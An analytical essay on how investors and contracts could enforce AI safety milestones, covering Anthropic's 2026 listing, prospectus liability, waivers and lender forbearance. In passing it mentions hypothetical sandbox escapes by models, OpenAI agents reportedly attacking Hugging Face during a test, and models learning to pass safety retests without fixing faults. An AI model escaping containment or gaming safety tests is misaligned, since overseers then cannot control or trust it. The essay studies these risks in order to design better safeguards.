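Anthropic's founders have weaker financial reasons than most shareholders to rush a release, because they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. They own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 9% of the company when employees' options are counted. If a long delay reduced the company's value by $100 billion, their shares would lose about $9.4 billion, of which they would personally have kept about $1.9 billion. The pledge also weakens their financial reason to prevent a loss caused by an unsafe model, so any extra caution would have to come from their beliefs about the risk.

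The structure therefore protects the founders' judgement whether it is good or bad. This should suit investors who think the founders understand the dangers better than the stock market does, but investors who suspect the founders are too optimistic lack the votes to overrule them and would have to persuade the trustees.

### What Jaan Tallinn's money influenced

Anthropic's first investors included people who cared more about safety than about profit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on AI risk for years, led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. He had earlier invested in DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014.

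In April 2023, Tallinn told the news outlet Semafor that he had hoped to steer AI companies towards safety by investing in them, and that he doubted this had worked. He was glad that a company as focused on safety as Anthropic existed, but he also saw it as proliferation, since it was one more company building powerful AI.

His experience is relevant because he had the motivation that ordinary investors may lack. He also invested at the start, when Anthropic had few other backers and a safety covenant would have been easiest to get. No public record appears to show that he asked for one. An investor in his position may prefer to rely on founders he trusts, and may fear that a strict contract would send them to an investor who cares less about safety. His money may still have helped in ways that are hard to measure, for example by letting the founders turn down investors who wanted more control.

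Anthropic's next large financing shows why a company might deny votes even to an investor who talks about safety. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the $580 million round in 2022, months before FTX collapsed. Dario Amodei has said in interviews that Anthropic gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board. The fraud and bankruptcy at FTX gave nobody a say in how Anthropic was run, and the bankruptcy managers later sold the stake.

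### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. About 956 million came from the company and 24 million from its founders, so Anthropic received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A private sale to business partners added $26 billion. Nvidia was due to buy $10 billion of that, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

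Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that the banks managing the sale could also buy up to 147 million more shares, which would raise another $12.2 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price.

Buyers had almost no chance to bargain over safety, because a fund that asked for a special covenant would have lost its place to one that did not. Asianet Newsable reports that buyers ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. About half of the institutions that applied received none, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

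OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, but Altman later said that the sale would not happen this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Asianet Newsable does not expect a listing before 2027. Until OpenAI lists, its private investors can still negotiate terms.

### What the prospectus told investors about safety

Anthropic also told buyers that safety might cost them money, because its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if that hurt the value of the shares in the near term. The Straits Times quotes a draft in which the company warned of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". These warnings would make it hard for a shareholder who later complained about a delayed model to claim surprise.

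Mowshowitz thinks the document understates both the danger and what Anthropic would give up to reduce it. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the alignment problem mostly as an ordinary business matter. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, because the company wants the whole industry to slow down together.

Amodei sounded firmer on the day of the listing, when he wrote that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe. Eleven days later he announced the delay in training described at the start, so the company acted on the promise soon after it had the money. But the promise is not a covenant, and shareholders have no contractual right to a payment if Anthropic breaks it.

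### How prospectus liability differs from a milestone

Buyers do have a strong legal claim if the prospectus was wrong. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue over a false statement of an important fact, or over the omission of a fact that made the document misleading. They do not have to show that the company knew of the error, so the law covers facts that an optimistic founder misstates in good faith. It does much less about sincere opinions, because the *Omnicare* decision described earlier limits section 11 claims over them.

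Suppose the company had falsely stated in its prospectus that no Claude model had ever left its test environment without permission. If the truth came out and the shares were worth $60 when the buyers sued, someone who had paid the offer price of $83 could claim up to $23 a share. Someone who had paid $111.50 on the first morning would have lost $51.50 a share but could still claim no more than $23, because the law counts losses only from the offer price. The company could reduce either claim by proving that something else, such as a general fall in technology shares, caused part of the drop.

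A milestone would have depended on what the system does, whereas liability under section 11 depends on what the company wrote. If Anthropic warns that its safeguards may fail and they then fail, the warning was accurate and buyers have no claim over it. Listing more dangers gives a company more protection, which is one reason for the 93 pages of risks.

That protection is limited, because a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for repeating general warnings about security risks after it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ social network. An AI developer that warned of possible sandbox escapes while hiding several real ones could face a similar claim.

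An investor who has agreed to a milestone also keeps the money until the test is over, whereas shareholders have already paid and must sue to get money back. They generally have to file within a year of when they found or should have found the error, and no more than three years after the offering. If they win, some of the money comes from a company they still partly own, as in the earlier warranty example.

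Section 11 also makes the banks that sell the shares liable unless they made a reasonable investigation, which puts pressure on them that a private milestone would not. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each earned more than $110 million from Anthropic's listing, according to the Irish Times, and had good reason to check its statements about incidents and testing. No public record appears to show how far they examined the models. The SEC does not check these statements for investors, and Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

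### What leverage remains

The Irish Times reports that Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash and has indicated that it will probably not sell new shares for the foreseeable future. Anthropic therefore no longer has to satisfy investors every year to raise money. Amazon may still provide $15 billion, equal to about 6.5% of Anthropic's cash, but the timing depends on Amazon's own construction schedule.

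Shareholders can still sell their shares. If selling lowers the share price, Anthropic loses no cash, but the shares it gives employees become less attractive and it raises less from each new share it sells. Shareholders can also vote on the directors whom the Trust does not choose, though the founders can outvote them.

Delaware law also lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, provided they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so even a small fund could bring a case. Winning would be hard, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would have made it. A board that had read the test results and judged the model safe would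 probably meet that standard even if it was wrong.

Suppliers may now have more influence than shareholders. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure at about $895 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months. A September draft of the prospectus, described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, gave a breakdown of the commitments it had made by then:

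| Partner | Minimum or expected spending | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Must pay any shortfall; can leave only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract and does not put it right |
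| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not stated |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up about 80% of the total. The Amazon contract averages $11 billion a year. None of the reported exit terms in these four contracts covers a decision by Anthropic to pause for safety.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. With no revenue, $230 billion would cover those five deals for a little over two years. Anthropic can therefore afford a delay of several months, but a pause of several years that also stopped its revenue from growing could leave it unable to pay.

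A pause in training would cost less than these figures suggest if Anthropic could use the idle computers for something else. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least 66% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on research, training and internal use, while customers wanted more capacity than it could offer. During a pause, Anthropic could sell those customers some of that capacity through its existing models, unless the safety problem affected those models too.

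The same companies often supply Anthropic's computers, own its shares and sell Claude to customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of conflicts of interest that could affect its access to computing power. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, but it could refuse to offer a model to its cloud customers until it had seen the safety tests. Amazon would then lose its fees on those sales. In 2025, fees were about 16 cents for every dollar of sales through Amazon and Google.

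## Would an investor enforce a failed safety milestone?

When a company misses a milestone, the investor can do only what the contract and the law allow. If the file assistant failed its test, the contract might allow one or more of these responses:

| Remedy | Example | Weakness when the failure concerns safety |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold money | The investor keeps the $5 million tranche | The company may release the product with other money |
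| Lower the price | The $5 million buys 12.5% of the company instead of 10% | The investor gets a better deal, but the release still goes ahead |
| Take board control | The investor appoints most of the directors | The new directors may want the release too |
| Demand repayment | The company returns the first tranche | It has usually spent the money |
| Require repairs and a retest | The company gets 60 days and a fresh test | It may learn to pass without fixing the fault |

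The model American contract has included terms for tranches since October 2025. The lawyer Kapen (2025) explains in *Milestone Money* that the contract's sample responses to a missed milestone are partial payment, an extension or a period of renegotiation. He adds that founder-friendly deals may let the investor pay at the original price if the company came close. Paying for a near miss makes sense for a sales target, because $1.9 million of revenue is nearly as good as $2 million, but it makes less sense for a milestone about a dangerous ability, because a model that almost refused to help plan a cyberattack still helped plan it.

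### Who takes control after a failure?

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) analyses how a founder and an investor should divide control when their aims conflict. In the model, the investor cares only about money. The founder, who starts with no money, also cares about private benefits such as reputation and the satisfaction of running the project.

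In an example from Hart's *Financial Contracting* (2001), scaled up here to millions of dollars, a founder owns 10% of a project and gets private benefits worth $100 million from continuing it. If continuing would lose $200 million, the founder and investor together would be better off closing the project. The founder would continue anyway, because 10% of the loss is only $20 million, but an investor in control would close it. If continuing would lose only $80 million, the private benefits would outweigh the loss, but the investor would still close the project.

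Aghion and Bolton conclude that the investor should have control when maximising profit does little damage to the founder's private benefits. Otherwise the founder should have control, provided the investor still expects to recover the investment. Venture contracts often follow this pattern, for example by giving investors control if earnings fall below a set level.

Hart notes that the model doesn't by itself explain why control passes to investors after bad results rather than good ones, since a successful company may also need a new chief executive. He suggests that founders would work less hard if success meant losing control. In a later model by Yerramilli (2011), either the investor has control throughout or managers keep it only after good interim results.

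A company can fail a safety test while its finances are excellent. Suppose releasing an unsafe assistant would earn $50 million and cause $300 million of harm to outsiders, which neither the investor nor the founder would pay for. An investor in control would release it. A founder who owned 10% of the company would refuse if avoiding the harm was worth more to them than their $5 million share. In that case, a clause that gave the investor control after the failed test would take it away from the only person willing to stop the release.

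Investor control helps with safety if releasing an unsafe product would cost the investor money, or if the investor appoints directors who care about the harm it would cause. It could also help against a founder who wants to launch such a product at a loss for reputation.

### Why investors waive conditions

The earlier two-payment example assumed that an unsafe product earns nothing, but some unsafe products would sell well, at least until something went wrong. Let u be what an unsafe product would earn for the investor, in millions of dollars, after any legal claims. At a 10% false-pass rate, a system that has failed the test has a 4.5% chance of being safe. The expected value of finishing it is therefore

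18.2 + 0.955u

This is more than the remaining $80 million payment if u is above about $65 million.

If an unsafe product would earn $100 million, finishing the project after a failure is worth about $114 million, or $34 million more than it costs. The investor gains by paying and the founder wants the money, so both would agree to waive the condition. The people the product might harm have no say. An investor who foresaw this would not want a binding condition, because stopping after every failure would cost an average of $22 million per project.

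The threshold falls as the investor pays more of the $100 million before the test:

| Left to pay after the test | The investor waives the failure if an unsafe product would earn more than |
|---|---|
| $80 million | $65 million |
| $50 million | $33 million |
| $20 million | $2 million |

Money already spent is a sunk cost. The investor cannot recover it by stopping, so only the remaining payment counts.

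Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show how sunk costs undermine a lender's threat to stop funding a project. Suppose a poor project needs $50 million in each of two years and then returns $70 million. No bank would knowingly fund it. But a bank that has already lent the first $50 million gains $20 million by lending the second, and a founder who expects this will apply for the loan. The bank would like to promise in advance never to lend the second $50 million, but the founder has no reason to believe that promise.

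The threat to stop funding becomes more believable if the first bank has no money left and must bring in another. The second bank takes part of the return, which gives the first less reason to monitor the project and make it more valuable. If this lowers the expected return from $70 million to $45 million, nobody will lend the second $50 million, so founders with poor projects do not apply.

In the model, new investors stay away after one refuses to pay because the project would lose them money, contrary to the common worry that a rival will always step in. But if an AI product that failed a safety test would still be profitable, several investors might want to fund it, and one who refused would lose the profit without preventing the release.

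Having many lenders also has a drawback in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, because they may refuse good projects that take a long time to pay off. A developer that needed an extra year for safety work could have trouble getting funding for the same reason.

### How often do lenders and buyers enforce?

Banks often take no action when a borrower breaks a loan condition. Bird, Ertan and colleagues (2022), in *Lender Forbearance*, studied 5,171 loan packages to 2,762 companies between 1996 and 2008. When a company broke a financial covenant, such as a limit on its debt relative to earnings, its lenders enforced the covenant about 11% of the time. Enforcement could mean charging a fee or renegotiating the loan.

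The enforcement rate varied between 5% and 18% over the period and was highest when credit was scarce. Lenders enforced less often when the borrower could easily raise money elsewhere, when more lenders had to agree, or when they had recently excused the same borrower. Bird and colleagues could not observe every change to a covenant, so they put more weight on these patterns than on the exact figure of 11%.

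Leading AI developers have had many willing investors, and lenders were more lenient toward borrowers in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because a loan covenant often serves as an early warning. A bank that excuses a small breach may have checked the company and found that it can still repay.

Buyers of drug companies often keep the money they promised for milestones. Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise* covers 128 deals with at least one milestone due by mid-2025. The companies missed 73% of the 609 milestones and met 22%, which earned them $6.5 billion. The rest were pending. A study by SRS Acquiom (2023), which represents sellers in such deals, found disputes over milestone payments in 28% of life-science takeovers. The parties had renegotiated 56% of those.

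A buyer has good reason to enforce these terms because it already owns the drug and saves money by not paying. A drug that fails its trials also usually cannot be sold, so u is close to zero. But a company can usually still sell an AI product that has failed a private safety test.

Sustainability-linked loans offer a closer parallel, because their cost depends on the borrower's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Annual lending tied to ESG goals grew from under $10 billion in 2016 to over $700 billion in 2021, mostly through these loans. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found no improvement in borrowers' ESG scores after they took out the loans. About 37% of the loans had no public, measurable targets or did not disclose how the targets affected the terms. ESG scores fell significantly at companies with these less transparent loans.

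Borrowers paid up to 0.18 percentage points more for the loans than for similar ordinary ones, mainly in fees. Kim and colleagues think the more open borrowers were certifying good conduct they had already adopted, while the others were buying a label. However, another study they cite found that European borrowers did improve. An AI developer could likewise advertise a "safety-linked" investment with secret terms that cost it nothing. Publishing the test, the pass mark and the amount at stake would make such a label more credible.

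### What OpenAI's investors did in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had no formal power to reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It did not say that he had released an unsafe model, and the dispute did not involve a funding condition.

Accounts differ on the role of safety in Altman's dismissal. In its March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI said that the board and Altman had lost trust in each other, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, safety was part of the complaint about his honesty, even though the board had not dismissed him over a particular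 safety decision.

Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. Venture investors, including Thrive Capital, pressed for his return. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal.

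OpenAI's investors had a financial reason to want Sam Altman back after the board fired him, whatever they thought about safety, because the company would have lost most of its value if its staff had left. The episode doesn't show whether the investors would have waived a failed safety test, but a board that blocked a profitable release could face the same threats from investors and employees.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

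Anthropic's main set of safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to pausing development if it could not make its models safe enough. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Anthropic removed that unconditional commitment in February 2026. The company still promises to follow its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals.

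Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had hoped its promise would lead to legislation or an international treaty, but that neither had happened. He argued that Anthropic could do useful safety research and call for regulation more credibly if it kept building leading models. A pause by Anthropic alone would also make the world only slightly safer if other companies released dangerous models anyway.

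Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies, was that the old commitments created pressure to underplay models' abilities in internal risk assessments, without much benefit to safety. He also thought the goals were so ambitious that they made progress harder.

Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepted the logic but found the change unsettling. He objected that Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" make certain commitments alone when it meant it would not. He thought the change showed that voluntary commitments do not work and that governments need to impose rules.

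Kaplan's argument resembles an investor's expectation that a rival will step in. The argument is reasonable if the rival would go ahead, but if every developer relies on it, none will pause. Competition was intense at the time, and OpenAI raised $110 billion at a $730 billion valuation that same week.

The change gave Anthropic more freedom to decide when caution was worthwhile. An investor with a covenant based on the earlier policy could have refused the change, but would probably have agreed to it if they worried that Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI.

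### How much power do AI founders have?

Founders can gain power over investors by threatening to leave. Investors put $2 billion into the AI company Thinking Machines at a $10 billion valuation, and co-founder Andrew Tulloch later left for Meta, according to Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders*. Many founders now receive 25% of their shares at once and 40% within a year, so they can leave early and still keep a large stake.

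Axios suggests that investors could ask for "key-man" clauses, which would let them exit if a named founder left. But such clauses might conflict with venture capital's founder-friendly culture. The terms of Tulloch's departure are not public, and his case is only weak evidence about AI founders in general.

Smaller instalments would also limit a founder's power. Bienz and Hirsch cite a model by Neher in which the founder can demand better terms once the investor has put money into a project that depends on the founder's skills. If the investor pays in stages, it has less to lose at any one time, and the company gradually depends less on the founder.

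Founders of small AI companies usually have fewer funding choices, which gives investors leverage, but investors may not use it to demand more careful work. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage AI start-ups. Many valued scientific rigour but said that influential outsiders such as investors and customers lacked the knowledge to appreciate it or cared more about business. The entrepreneurs responded with exaggerated marketing that they privately disliked. The interviews did not concern safety milestones, but investors who cannot recognise careful testing are unlikely to insist on it.

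### Could a contract make waivers harder?

An investor and a founder can usually change their contract if they both want to drop a condition. To make the condition hold, they would have to give somebody else a right that they could not later take away.

The investor and the company could let an independent assessor decide whether the company may release the model. A clause in the investment contract might not be enough, because the parties could amend it and dismiss the assessor. The company could instead give the assessor a special share and write into its constitution that a release requires that shareholder's consent. This would be a strong check, but it could make the company too cautious, because people would blame the assessor for an accident and the assessor would gain nothing from a useful product.

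Automatic escrow would prevent the investor from controlling the $80 million until the test. But escrow agents generally follow joint instructions from the investor and the company, who could tell the agent to release the money to the company even after a failed test. If the agent returned the money to the investor, the investor could reinvest it in the company under a new contract.

An irrevocable instruction to give the money to charity after a failure would prevent both, but it would make the investment much less attractive. In the original example, where unsafe products earn nothing, 66% of projects fail the test, so the investor would expect to give away about $53 million. This would cut the project's value to the investor from $61 million to $8 million.

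Investors could also agree to impose the same safety milestone, so that a company that failed it could not get the money from another member of the group. But an investor outside the group could still provide the money, and competition law may restrict agreements not to fund a company.

The chance of enforcement would depend heavily on the group's voting rule. Suppose ten investors each have a 90% chance of wanting to waive a failure and decide independently. If enforcement needs six votes, the chance of enforcement is about 0.015%. If a waiver needs all ten votes, the chance that at least one investor blocks it is about 65%. In practice, investors would influence one another, and an investor with a veto might use it to negotiate a better price instead of demanding a safer product.

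Finally, the investor could agree to pay a penalty to outsiders if it funded a release after a failed test. To change the investor's decision, the penalty would have to exceed about $34 million if the unsafe product would earn $100 million, and about $225 million if it would earn $300 million. A fixed penalty could therefore stop a modestly profitable release but not a very profitable one.

The outsiders would need a right to the money that the investor and founder could not cancel. Courts may also refuse to enforce the payment if they regard it as a punishment out of proportion to any legitimate interest in the contract. An investor who only wants returns would have little reason to agree to such a payment unless customers or regulators demanded it.

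### What strict enforcement can damage

Withholding money can destroy a company that might have fixed its problem. Keane, in *Hedging a bet or starving startups of cash*, describes Plynk, an Irish payments start-up that announced a €25 million funding round divided into tranches. It reportedly missed a target, ran short of cash and closed soon afterwards.

If an investor withheld money after a failed safety milestone, an AI company might dismiss safety staff while keeping its existing products on sale. A developer with large computing commitments could run out of money especially quickly. The contract could reduce this damage by requiring the investor to keep paying for safety repairs and monitoring while withholding money for sales and larger models. The investor would need to check how the company spent the money, since managers could describe ordinary product work as a safety repair.

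Severe penalties also give founders a reason to hide failures, but an additional penalty for concealment can outweigh it. Suppose a founder loses $50 million by reporting a failed test. A founder who hides the failure has a 40% chance of being caught and losing $150 million, which is the same $50 million plus $100 million for the concealment. The expected cost of hiding the failure is $60 million, so reporting it is cheaper.

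If the penalty for failing rises to $100 million, reporting a failure costs that full amount, while hiding it costs an average of $80 million. The stricter contract therefore makes concealment worthwhile, as would any penalty above about $67 million with these numbers. An investor who wants honest reports should impose a much heavier penalty for hiding a failure than for reporting one.

Karnofsky's account of pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments suggests that assessments can be skewed without deliberate lying, because staff who know that a high risk rating would stop development may interpret uncertain results more favourably. An outside assessor may reduce that pressure but can still miss evidence that the company never collected.

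### When is it better to retest than to stop?

A retest makes most sense after the company has found and repaired the fault. In the two-payment example, suppose a $15 million repair makes half of the unsafe systems safe. About 52% of the systems that failed the first test are then safe. If they take a new test that is as accurate as the first, 91% of those that pass are safe. Even if unsafe products earn nothing, repairing and retesting is worth about $132 million to the investor, on average, after paying for the repair.

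Repeating the test without a repair is much less reassuring. If the errors in the two tests are independent, about 14% of the failed systems pass the second time, and only 30% of those are safe. An investor who cares only about returns would still make the $80 million payment, because a 30% chance of earning $400 million is worth $120 million.

The company might also make a change that helps the assistant pass without making it safer. If 60% of unsafe systems then pass the retest, only about 7% of those that pass are safe. The contract should therefore require the company to explain the original failure and what it changed, and a tester should write new questions. The contract should also limit the number of attempts, because an unsafe system may eventually pass by luck.

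Stopping is usually better if the same serious fault returns after a repair and nobody can explain why. It is also better if further training or testing could itself cause harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any release. An investor worried about this would need a condition that stops training or testing as well as release.
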